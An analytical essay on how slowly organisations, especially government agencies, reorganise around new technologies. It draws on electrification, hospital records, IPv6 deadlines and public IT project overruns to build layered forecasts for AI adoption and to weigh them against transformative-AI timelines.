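Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, wrote the classic account of how long organisations take to rearrange their work around a new technology. In History News Network's retelling, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity had made business more efficient. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts, so its owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine.

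At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some energy, but the work moved through the building as before. The larger gains came from unit drive, a separate motor for each machine. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them on one floor and run only the ones they needed. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates this shift to 1880–1930 and finds that getting more output from the same labour and capital mattered more than saving energy. By the 1920s, electricity supplied over half of the power in factories, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) links the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new kind of factory. Immigration had also fallen, which raised wages and gave employers another reason to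 save labour, so electricity probably does not explain the whole jump.

David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, says the delay occurred because replacing old factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose an old steam factory costs $100 a day to run and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory costs $70 a day to run plus $40 a day to pay off the construction, or $110 in total, so the owner keeps the old one. A newcomer has to pay for construction either way, which raises the cost of a steam factory to $140 a day, so the newcomer chooses electricity. The better design therefore spreads only as fast as old factories wear out and new firms enter.

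Government agencies, like the owners of old factories, have existing processes to keep running. The IRS, for example, has its old taxpayer file. But unlike a factory owner, the IRS cannot lose customers to a new firm. The nearest equivalent to a new factory in government is a new programme, such as Britain's furlough scheme, which had no old process to keep running. If David's account carries over, AI should change new programmes first and old ones much later.

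### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology have to spend staff time training people, redesigning procedures and cleaning up data. Official statistics count most of this work as a cost but do not count what it produces as an investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this makes the technology at first look less productive than it is, and later more productive than it is.

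A hypothetical claims office with 100 employees shows how the measurement goes wrong. Each employee decides ten claims a week. For two years, ten employees redesign the process instead of deciding claims, and afterwards all 100 can decide 12 each a week.

| Year | Staff deciding claims | Staff redesigning the process | Claims decided per week | Claims per employee | Weekly output if the redesign counts |
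|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1,200 | 12 | 1,200 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, so anyone who evaluated the project in year 2 would report a failure. It then rises by 33%. If the redesign counts as output, productivity does not fall, and the later rise is only 20%. Even the 20% overstates the improvement, because the statistics leave the new process out of the office's inputs, although it is an asset like a machine.

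Official statistics appear to have substantially understated productivity as computers spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it) was 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017, once they counted hidden investment in software and hardware. Their 2018 working paper put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. By these estimates, official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years, decades after offices first bought computers. The same paper found that hidden investment in AI had a small but growing effect.

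These estimates infer unrecorded investment partly from firms' stock market values. Government agencies have no share price, so the method doesn't work for them. US national accounts also value most government services at what they cost to provide, so an agency could double its work per employee without raising measured productivity.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse a useless tool, because its first two years look the same as a good tool's. The difference is whether staff are making hidden investments, such as new procedures and skills, that could pay off later. In the British Copilot trials, most staff got a licence and kept their old procedures. They invested little beyond what they learned by practising, so the J-curve is a weak reason to expect their savings to grow.

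### Hospital records after 2009

The HITECH Act of 2009 offered American hospitals money to adopt electronic health records quickly. Payments began in 2011 and eventually came to more than $30 billion for hospitals and doctors together. From October 2014, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, cut its payments to hospitals that had not complied.

Hospitals responded quickly to the law. The share with at least a basic electronic health record system rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 12.2% in 2009 and 83.8% in 2015, according to MeriTalk's *Nearly All Hospitals Have Electronic Health Records, Study Finds*. The share grew by an average of about 12 percentage points a year after the law, compared with about three in the year before it. These figures exclude federal hospitals such as VA's.

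The date of adoption depends on the definition. In 2011, 28% of hospitals had software certified as meeting federal standards, according to EHRIntelligence's *ONC Outlines Health IT Interoperability Progress in Report to Congress*. (ONC is the federal health IT office.) That share reached 96% in 2015 and passed 99% by 2024. But only 84% of hospitals had a basic system in 2015. This lower figure is closer to organisational adoption, since a hospital could own certified software without using it.

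Most hospitals had electronic records within six years of the law, but a basic form of sharing was still incomplete after 15 years. In 2024, 99% of hospitals let patients view their records online, but only 62% let them submit their own health data and 56% allowed imports of records from other organisations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. A system can also be in use without fitting the work, as VA found with its own record programme.

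The evidence that the spending raised productivity is much weaker. The most relevant study, Dranove, Forman and colleagues' *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (2014), covers thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009. Costs rose at first when hospitals adopted electronic records. After three years they fell at hospitals in places where skilled IT staff were easier to find, such as cities. Elsewhere, costs were still higher after six years. The J-curve fits the first group but not the second, which did not reach the upward part in the period studied.

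Those hospitals also adopted before the subsidies, so they presumably expected some benefit. A hospital that bought a system to collect a payment or avoid a penalty had less reason to redesign its work. I expect later adopters gained less, though the study cannot test this. The subsidies are therefore good evidence that money can speed up access, but they are not evidence that it speeds up reorganisation.

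### Twenty years of IPv6 deadlines

The US government set deadlines to speed up its own adoption of IPv6 but provided almost no money. Every device on the internet needs a numerical address. The older system, IPv4, has only about four billion, which is too few, so engineers developed IPv6 in 1998 to provide a practically unlimited number. The two systems are not directly compatible, so most organisations run both during the switch, which is called dual stack.

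Federal News Network reports that the White House first ordered agencies to move to IPv6 in 2005, with a 2008 deadline that most of them missed. A 2010 memo, described in eWeek's *White House Sets IPv6 Adoption Timeline for Federal Agencies*, set deadlines of 2012 for public-facing servers and 2014 for internal applications that connect to the public internet. In 2020, OMB required agencies to start switching off IPv4 and set targets for the share of devices using only IPv6. The IRS results come from *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA.

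| Deadline | Requirement | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Agency networks can use IPv6 | Most agencies missed it |
| September 2012 | Public-facing servers use IPv6 | 16% of 1,494 federal domains ready |
| September 2014 | Internal applications that reach the public internet use IPv6 | None of 25 at the IRS by 2024 |
| September 2023 | 20% of devices use only IPv6 | 28 of more than 200,000 at the IRS |
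| September 2025 | 80% of devices use only IPv6 | No agency had announced success by October 2025 |

The deadlines had some effect on access. Four days before the 2012 deadline, 11% of federal domains fully supported IPv6, compared with 1% in industry, according to Nextgov's *Many agencies to miss IPv6 deadline* (2012). The 16% in Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012) came just afterwards, so agencies made a late rush. The test was strict, since a domain passes only if every web, mail and name service it offers works over IPv6, according to NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status*.

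Hardly any of this work led agencies to give up IPv4. Of the 28 IRS devices that used only IPv6, 18 went offline because of communication problems, and the other ten were in development or test environments. The IRS told TIGTA that some taxpayers and business partners could only use IPv4, so dropping it would cut them off. Of the agency's 14 public-facing servers and services, 13 could use both protocols (dual stack), so adoption on them was 93% if dual stack counts and zero under the 2020 definition.

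The Defense Department ended two attempts to move to IPv6 over security concerns, one begun in 2003 and another after the 2010 memo, according to The Register (2020). In HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force blames slow adoption on old systems, tight budgets, scarce expertise and the lack of any penalty for missing a deadline. The former co-chair helped design the policy and still supports it. The article infers from the absence of announcements that no agency had met the 2025 target, and the IRS audit makes that inference more plausible.

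Agencies got much of their IPv6 access from their suppliers. IPinfo's *The State of IPv6 Across US Government* found that 27% of domains in its federal category, which includes some non-federal domains, were reachable over IPv6. Across all levels of government, external cloud and content-delivery companies served 88% of the domains that had IPv6, and government-run networks served 2.4%. When a supplier turned IPv6 on by default, its government customers got it without changing anything. An AI feature that arrives in an office software update can spread the same way, and it will look like adoption in a survey before anyone has changed a procedure.

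The spread of IPv6 is a better guide to AI integration that depends on outsiders than to individual use of AI. An agency that adopts IPv6 alone gains little, because its partners still need IPv4. An AI claims process has a similar problem if it needs every hospital to send records in the same format, whereas a caseworker can benefit from a chatbot immediately.

### Survivors and starting dates

The hospital and IPv6 cases suggest that payments and penalties work better than memos, but they don't prove it. The difference may instead reflect the technologies themselves, since electronic records offered hospitals some benefit of their own and IPv6 offered agencies very little. Two cases are also too few to provide the distribution that reference class forecasting needs. Later work following Comin and Hobijn provides more than a thousand estimates, but they cover only 31 technologies, many of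 them closely related, such as cars and trucks.

Those databases also include only technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose ones that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, which leaves out inventions that never caught on, such as passenger airships. The median lag for the chosen technologies is 36 years. If one in three promising technologies never spread, the median lag for all promising technologies would equal the 75th percentile for the successful ones, which is somewhere between 36 and 81 years. This bias matters less for forecasting access to general-purpose AI, which has already spread widely among individuals, than for forecasting reorganisation around it, because nobody yet knows whether that will spread.

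The length of a lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues give electric cars a lag of 37 years because they count from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Counting from the electric cars of the 1890s would give more than a century, and counting from the mass-market models of about 2010 would give almost no lag. The same choice affects any forecast for AI. Factories reorganised around electricity about 40 years after the first generating stations opened. The same delay would put the equivalent change for AI in the early 2060s if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or in the 1990s if counted from the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name.

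## Whether general-purpose AI belongs with past IT projects

Forecasting AI adoption at a single agency requires closer comparisons than factories or steamships, and government IT projects are the best documented. Supporters of rapid adoption have serious objections to this comparison. General-purpose models come ready-made, staff use them without waiting for a project, and the same models can write software and carry out office procedures. How much these differences weaken the base rates from past IT projects depends on the stage of adoption.

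### Buying a model instead of building a system

An agency that rents a general-purpose model does not have to design or write it. If IT projects mostly go wrong during development, renting should remove most of the risk.

Public bodies have bought ready-made software for decades, however, and it has not prevented large overruns. In Budzier and Flyvbjerg's data, standard packages ran far over budget more often than systems written to order. Overruns of this kind affected 41% of data management projects and 14% of IT infrastructure projects. An AI claims tool needs records from several other systems, so it is closer to data management than to a server upgrade.

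Other work by the same group points the other way. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* suggests that bespoke design drives extreme overruns and that modular design helps prevent them, and McKinsey suggests that off-the-shelf software may lower the risk of replacing old systems. Neither source tests this directly. The findings are compatible if the problems come from adapting software to an agency's rules and records, because a heavily altered package is effectively bespoke. Agencies may also have bought packages for their most complicated projects, which would make packages look worse than they are.

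Staff configure a software package by setting options and sometimes writing code, but they can instruct an AI model in plain language, and it can read a scanned letter that nobody has converted into database fields. That may remove much of the adaptation, but not all of it. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reviewed 43 studies, consulted 21 experts and identified 13 data-related obstacles, including records locked in separate systems, outdated infrastructure and unclear legal authority to share data. The studies date from 2010 to 2024, so messy formats probably matter less now, but an agency still needs the legal right to give a model its files.

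### Staff who adopt it themselves

Many IT systems disappoint because employees avoid them. McKinsey lists user adoption as one of four factors that affect a project's success, alongside strategy, technology and governance. An agency whose staff already use chatbots every week therefore has an advantage in introducing AI that it didn't have when introducing a new payroll system.

But McKinsey found that governance had the strongest effect on cost and delay, and employees cannot supply that for themselves. A caseworker can choose to summarise a medical file with a chatbot, but cannot decide that the summary may replace the file as the basis for a decision, who answers for a mistake, or whether the office now needs fewer reviewers. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) synthesises recent research, without new data, to argue that governments benefit from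 AI only when they also change their routines, structures and culture. "Only" seems too strong, since a caseworker who writes letters faster gains something without any reorganisation.

Self-adoption is a good reason to drop IT projects as the reference class for individual use, but not for integration, because managers, lawyers and legislators still make the decisions that integration requires.

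### When AI writes the software

The best evidence that AI has reduced the work of making software comes from hobbyists who decompile video games, reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the rebuilt code must produce exactly the same machine instructions as the original. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that this used to take a team of volunteers years for a moderately sized game. In October 2026 the administrator of decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced its closure because AI had overrun the community.

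One project shows how quickly people can now rebuild software with AI agents. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, Heumann (2026) describes spending part of three months directing agents to rebuild a shooting game, with help from a few other people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the game was 2009's *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, and 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.) Koebler also found mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office.

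This matters for government because the oldest public systems resemble the software that AI is now helping people reverse-engineer, which includes bank mainframes, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*. TechSpot attributes the progress partly to having a known answer to check against. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering programs without their source code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026). These results suggest how much checking helps, since the extra 11 percentage points are useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A hobbyist can compare a rebuilt game with the original, but an agency that wants a new claims process has no finished version to compare against.

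Agencies replacing an old system can run past cases through both versions to see whether the results agree. This works well when the new system only has to do the same job on newer machines. It works badly when the new system must also do something different, as Universal Credit had to when it merged six benefits. Matching the old results also reproduces the old system's mistakes.

Hobbyists can also accept lower standards than a benefits office. The administrator of decomp.dev complained of people racing to release "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games. A crash in a game wastes someone's evening, but a payroll system that works only most of the time leaves some employees unpaid or paid the wrong amount, as happened with Canada's Phoenix system.

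Even where AI makes construction much cheaper, the ratio of actual to budgeted cost may not improve. Suppose an agency budgets $100 million for a project, including $40 million for construction, then spends an unplanned $30 million cleaning up old records. The project costs 1.3 times its budget. If AI cuts construction costs by 80% and the agency budgets for that, the estimate falls to $68 million. With the same unplanned work, the actual cost is $98 million, or 1.44 times the budget. The project costs $32 million less, but the overrun is larger relative to the budget. A forecaster could therefore keep the old distribution of cost ratios and still expect AI to lower the total cost.

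### The part of a project that AI cannot shorten

The effect on time follows from how much of a project construction takes up. If construction takes a share *s* of the total and AI cuts construction time by a proportion *c*, then

new duration = old duration × (1 − *s* × *c*)

The average public project in McKinsey's data took 3.9 years, but McKinsey gives no breakdown by phase. If we assume that construction takes 40% of that time and that AI cuts construction time by 80%, the project takes 3.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), or about 2.7 years. Even if construction took no time, the project would still take 3.9 × 0.6, or about 2.3 years. The same relationship appears in computing as Amdahl's law, under which the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up.

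| Construction's share of project time | AI halves construction time | AI cuts it by 80% | Construction takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 40% | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 60% | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |

A forecast depends about as much on the share of a project assumed to be construction as on the power of the AI. If two forecasters agree that AI will cut construction time by 80%, but one thinks construction takes 60% of a project and the other thinks 20%, their forecasts will differ by more than a year.

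AI could also shorten the remaining work, such as drafting requirements, comparing bids and writing training material. In the 40% case, after an 80% cut in construction, shortening everything else by a fifth would bring the project down from 2.7 years to 2.2. That saves more time than eliminating the rest of construction, so once coding is fast, AI may be more useful in other parts of the project.

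Some of the remaining work depends on people outside the project. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing* lists external dependencies and uncertainty about policy and legislation among the factors that affect delivery. It also cites a survey in which 85% of agencies listed digital and IT skills among their most critical shortages, and 46% listed project management. AI might considerably ease the shortage of digital and IT skills, but projects would still depend on parliament to settle the rules that the software has to apply.

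To replace the assumed 40% with a measurement, researchers would need the dates on which each project was approved, signed its contract, began development, produced a working version, passed its tests and went live. Records of staff hours would not be enough, because a project can wait months for a signature that takes a minute. Budgets would not be enough either, because they measure money, not time. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Global learnings and experience* puts digital technologies at about two-thirds of the average Australian project's budget, but that category is probably much broader than writing code. If construction took the same share of a project's time, cutting construction time by 80% would leave a total of 1.8 years, which is best read as an optimistic limit.

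Construction's share also depends on when the project is counted as starting. Danish ministries spent an average of 17 months between deciding to begin a project and starting development. If a similar period came before the 3.9 years, construction would fall from 40% of the total to 29%.

Another way to estimate the share is to compare projects that use AI for coding with similar ones that do not, and to rearrange the formula:

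*s* = (1 − new duration / old duration) / *c*

If AI cut coding time by 80% but whole projects finished only 16% sooner, coding would have taken about 20% of the original project time. Comparing agencies that use AI coding tools with those that don't would need care, because the first to use them may also be better managed. The 20% estimate also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If lawyers are drafting regulations while programmers work, and the lawyers take longer, faster programming won't shorten the project.

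### Agents that follow existing procedures

Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors to get the full benefit, but an AI agent may be able to fit into an office as it is. It can open the same screens as a caseworker, read the same letters and fill in the same forms. If so, an agency could gain from AI without the slow reorganisation that delayed the benefits of earlier technologies.

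The argument that AI agents could do whole tasks without reorganisation is the hardest to answer from past records, because earlier software could not do this. Research on the need for reorganisation mostly covers less capable systems, and the British Copilot trial did not include agents. An agent that handled claims from start to finish under existing rules would be good evidence that past IT projects are no longer the right comparison.

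The gain would still have a limit. Suppose a caseworker spends an hour on a claim, and an agent can do that work, but the rules require a person to check the evidence for 20 minutes. Each caseworker can then handle three times as many claims, though claims that need hospital records would still have to wait for them. Any further gain requires a shorter check, and at some point it becomes too short to be a real check. The agency would then have changed who is responsible for the decision, which is the kind of change that agents were supposed to make unnecessary.

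Existing procedures also rely on staff noticing things that nobody wrote down, such as a claimant who has clearly misunderstood a question. Xavier notes that, as of early 2026, leading models excelled in difficult fields but still failed at some tasks that look simpler, including recovering from errors in longer work. Models have improved since, but an agency cannot assume that its procedures were designed to catch the failures that remain.

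An agency also gains nothing from an agent if its staffing, queues and decisions all stay the same. If one of them changes, managers have to decide what to do with the freed staff or the faster decisions. Agents may make those choices easier to carry out, which could save considerable time, but a forecaster should assume that agents remove only the need to reorganise software and forms.

### Models that improve during the rollout

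A payroll package bought in 2010 was usually much the same when it went live, but AI models now change a great deal within one project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 44% of the SRE-Bench challenges in one attempt, while GPT-6 Astra failed 12%. A project that stalled because its model made too many mistakes could recover when the agency switched to a newer one.

A better model can only rescue a project whose problem is the model. It would not have restored the functions that managers of Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, dropped to save money, or the pay advisers the government had dismissed.

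Fast improvement in AI can also make a project pointless before it ends. decomp.dev, a site that tracks decompilation projects, started in 2024 and closed its public index in October 2026, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Its progress bars were meant to encourage volunteers when every fraction of a percent took human effort, and AI removed that need. An agency that spends four years building elaborate checks around the weaknesses of a 2026 model could similarly finish in 2030 with a system whose design no longer makes sense.

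Waiting for better tools sometimes makes sense. Under the 40% assumption, an agency that starts now with the old tools finishes in 3.9 years. If it waits a year for tools that cut construction time by 80%, it finishes in 3.7 years, including the wait. If the new tools only halve construction time, it finishes in 4.1. An agency can often do better than either by starting on the law, data and staffing now and choosing its model late. It needs a contract that lets it switch models, and it must retest the whole process after each switch, because a model that is better on average may still get some cases wrong that the old one got right.

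Model improvement is mainly a reason for forecasters to widen the range of outcomes they predict. More projects may recover from a bad start, and more may end early because something better has appeared. Databases of finished projects would leave out the ones that ended early, though they would include the ones that recovered.

### Why the old record may still apply

IT projects whose managers thought them unique have tended to run further over budget, so people who expect AI to be different have to explain why that belief is better founded this time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each additional point was associated with about five more percentage points of cost overrun, a difference of about 45 points between projects rated one and those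 rated ten. The estimated risk of an overrun of 76% or more was 1% at the bottom of the scale and 37% at the top.

Of the 23 projects that managers rated nine or ten, 18 were complex replacements of legacy systems. The researchers found an earlier, similar project for each of the 23. A manager at a logistics company gave the top score to installing a standard warehouse package because nobody had yet installed it in the Czech Republic, although the company already ran it at nearly 1,000 sites.

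The study is a useful warning, but its evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Managers rated uniqueness after their projects had ended, so some may have called a project unique to excuse its overrun, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that their analysis cannot rule this out statistically. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 10 to 78 points. Perceived uniqueness was not significantly related to delay, and only six of the projects were public.

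The test of actual uniqueness was also lenient. A project counted as having a precedent if the researchers could find one with a similar scope in the same organisation or industry. By that standard, an AI agent that decides benefit claims would probably count as similar to any earlier claims system, whatever it could do. The conclusion that truly unique projects hardly exist therefore depends partly on how broadly the researchers defined similarity.

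The size of overruns in the Oxford data also stayed roughly constant from 2002 to 2014, while cloud computing and smartphones changed how organisations ran their software. Better tools evidently did not make forecasts more accurate, probably in part because organisations responded by planning more ambitious systems or trimming their estimates. The same could happen with AI, which is a reason to keep the old cost ratios, though not the old prices. But people still wrote code by hand throughout that period, so the result is weak evidence about a technology that writes code.

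The most persuasive reason to keep past IT projects as the reference class is that many causes of their delays remain. Public bodies must still follow procurement rules, justify decisions to courts and obtain legal authority to share records. Nikiforova and colleagues argue that barriers can persist even when a technical solution exists, because organisations respond to legal mandates, professional norms and the example of their peers as well as to efficiency. A better model doesn't change a statute that requires a named official to sign a decision. Governments can change such rules, and the furlough scheme showed how quickly a public body can act when ministers want speed. A forecaster who expects AI integration to be much faster than past projects should look for new laws and simpler purchasing, as well as better models.

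### Whether AI adds links between systems

Extreme overruns may come from chain reactions among connected components. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have simulated this explanation but not tested it on real projects. They compare a large IT project to a forest in which lightning strikes one cluster of trees, and the damage depends on how many other clusters the fire can reach. In a project, some connections appear only as developers respond to changing requirements, so no plan can list them all. If this explanation is right, whether AI belongs with past projects depends partly on whether it adds connections.

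A simplified calculation shows why a few extra connections can matter so much. Let *R* be the average number of further components that each troubled component disturbs:

*R* = links per component × chance that a problem passes along a link

If *R* is below 1, the components are alike and the chains do not loop back, one fault disturbs an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) components, including the first. With 1.5 links per component and a 40% chance that a problem passes along each link, *R* is 0.6 and a fault disturbs 2.5 components. With two links per component, a third more, *R* is 0.8 and a fault disturbs five components, twice as many. The researchers' simulation had 300 components and 450 links, and every problem passed along every link, so *R* was 1.5. When *R* is above 1, a single fault can spread through much of the system.

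AI can add links in several ways. A claims agent may need medical records, payment history, identity checks and current law, each held in a separate system with its own owner. If the agency uses one model in dozens of procedures, they all depend on it, and an update by the supplier could disrupt them all in the same week. The simulation had a shared component like this, connected to 75 others.

AI can also remove the need for some links between systems. A model that reads ordinary documents does not need a specially built interface for each source, and a desk chatbot that connects to nothing has no links. An agent that uses existing screens lets the agency leave the underlying system unchanged, but it still depends on those screens. Redesigning one page could stop the agent working, and there might be no record of the connection. AI that reads old code could also find undocumented dependencies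 before they cause trouble.

Better testing lowers the other term in the formula, the chance that a component passes on a problem. If AI raises the number of links per component to two but AI-written tests cut that chance from 40% to 20%, *R* is 0.4 and a fault disturbs only 1.7 components on average, fewer than before AI. AI could therefore make extreme overruns more or less common, depending on how agencies build it in. Earlier research cited by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that separating a system's modules can reduce the risk of digitisation projects. An AI tool that an agency can switch off without stopping the claims process probably carries less risk than one that every other step relies on.

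### A layered forecast

No single reference class fits all of this evidence, but a forecaster can use several. Flyvbjerg et al. advise managers who can find no direct precedent to break a project into parts that have precedents. Someone planning to move data into a new system, for example, should ask people who have done such moves. A layered forecast does the same for the stages of AI adoption, using office tools as the class for individual use and IT projects as the class for integration. Federal AI pilots can serve for the stage in between.

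| Stage | Reference class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Individual use | Office tools | Use spreads along an S-shaped curve without a formal project |
| Organisational adoption | US federal AI pilots | 20% to 40% of pilots enter service within a year |
| Integration | Public IT projects | Even odds of staying within budget, a one-in-seven chance of at least doubling it, a four-in-five chance of finishing late |

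Flyvbjerg et al. recommend a similar approach to the S-curve when they discuss mobile texting. A conference participant had called texting a unique project because it took a few weeks to develop and nobody foresaw its growth. Others replied that the spread of the telegraph, telephone and fax would have suggested a slow start followed by rapid growth. But no database of office tools compares with the Oxford group's records of IT projects, so this class of tools gives the shape of the curve but not its speed.

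Estimates of adoption speed have to come from data on AI itself rather than from past IT projects. Gallup found that 28% of US public employees used AI at work in mid-2024 and 43% in late 2025. An S-curve through those two points gives about 54% for late 2026, and assuming an eventual ceiling of 80% or 100% of staff barely changes the result. Any two points will fit such a curve, so only the next comparable survey can test it. A figure near 43% would suggest that growth had stalled, and one near 70% that use was spreading much faster than the curve allows.

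Existing cases provide a partial test of the layers. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil reached more than a million people in about six months, but a forecast that treated it as an ordinary IT project would have predicted years. A forecast that applied GenAI.mil's speed to claims decisions would have been too fast, as VA's inventory shows.

Two Brazilian control offices fit the scheme less well. They changed an official process and reported much shorter processing times within about a year, using free chatbots and a 20-hour course, without an IT project. One solution is to limit the IT class to tools that connect directly to official records. This would exclude the Brazilian offices, whose staff removed personal details and entered the text themselves.

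That repair came after the result was known, and anyone can choose layers to suit a conclusion. For example, an enthusiast could call a claims agent an office tool because it works through ordinary screens, while a sceptic could call a chatbot licence an IT project because the agency had to sign a contract. Assigning one of three classes to each of three stages already allows 27 combinations. The reference class problem remains, but it is harder to see because each choice looks like a small technical decision.

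The predictions for every layer can be tested. Forecasters can write down the rule for sorting tools before the results come in, then count the late projects. If 20 integration projects have the usual rate of delay, about 16 should finish late. The chance of 12 or fewer finishing late would be only about 3%, so that result would be good evidence that AI integration differs from past IT projects.

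Extreme cost overruns would take longer to test because they are rarer. If 14% of projects at least double in cost, a sample of 50 should include about seven, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 2%. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports 495 out of 4,677 for IT projects of all kinds, a rate of about 11%, which raises the chance of two or fewer to about 9%. Forecasters would have to fix the list of projects at the start and count unfinished ones as late once their deadlines pass. Otherwise quick successes would dominate the early results and make AI look better than it is.

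They can also compare rival forecasts by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of AI integration projects turn out to be late. A forecaster who gave each project an 80% chance of being late, using the old base rate, would score 0.28. One who gave each a 20% chance, on the theory that AI spreads like email, would score 0.40. The old base rate would be more accurate than the 20% forecast but less accurate than giving every project a 50% chance, which would score 0.25.

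Scoring forecasts is slow because projects that agencies approve in 2026 may not finish until 2029 or 2030. Until then, a forecaster can borrow a method that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe. A Swedish official had to estimate the cost of decommissioning nuclear power stations, which no country had done on a planned, national scale. The official used the cost risk of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, reasoning that a longer and less familiar job was unlikely to be less risky. Sweden collected money on that basis and planned to revise the estimate as it learned more.

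The same reasoning supports treating the cost risk of past IT projects as a minimum for deep AI integration, because agencies have less experience with it. It does not support treating their duration as a minimum, because AI may shorten construction. For a tool connected to official records, a reasonable starting forecast is 3.9 years from approval, or 2.7 years if the agency can show that construction takes about 40% of its projects' time and that AI has already cut that time by 80%.

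## What this means for forecasts of transformative AI

An agency that approves a deeply integrated AI tool today can expect to wait about three to four years for it. Some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human experts well before then. Both expectations could be right, because forecasts of transformative AI combine claims about what AI will be able to do with claims about what organisations will do with it. The record of slow government projects is evidence about what organisations will do with AI, but very weak evidence about what AI will be able to do.

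### What depends on slow organisations

AI research inside laboratories depends least on bureaucracies. An AI company can give its researchers a new model at once and change their procedures without asking a legislature. It still needs electricity and permission to build data centres, so governments can affect its pace. Economic growth depends more on bureaucracies, because government is a large part of the economy and regulators control entry to other parts, such as medicine. A government's ability to respond to AI depends almost entirely on bureaucracies, since its agencies would have to test models, enforce rules and manage emergencies.

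*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise separates capability from deployment and societal transformation. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to adopt the machines, was 2116. The 69-year gap suggests the respondents expected slow deployment. But changes in wording shifted answers about the same milestone by 10 to 15 years, so wording may explain some of the gap.

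### What each position assumes about organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, because new methods, such as language models, have to become products, and organisations then have to change their work to use those products well. Developers also learn from use, and where mistakes could do serious harm they can expand use only gradually. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve.

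They take the outside view of a whole technology, assuming that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to spread as they did, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Yet they reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because it has no useful reference class. The two positions are compatible because researchers have measured how past technologies spread but have no past superintelligences to study. The diffusion record has its own problems, though, such as leaving out technologies that never caught on.

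Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take fast progress more seriously. They study recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They also think people can alter that pace. In medicine, for example, enthusiasts predict that AI will quickly cure most diseases and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, while Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation or new rules could shorten the trials. On this view, the base rates for government projects describe what happens without reform.

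The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown in development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

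Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Their simpler extrapolations place the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

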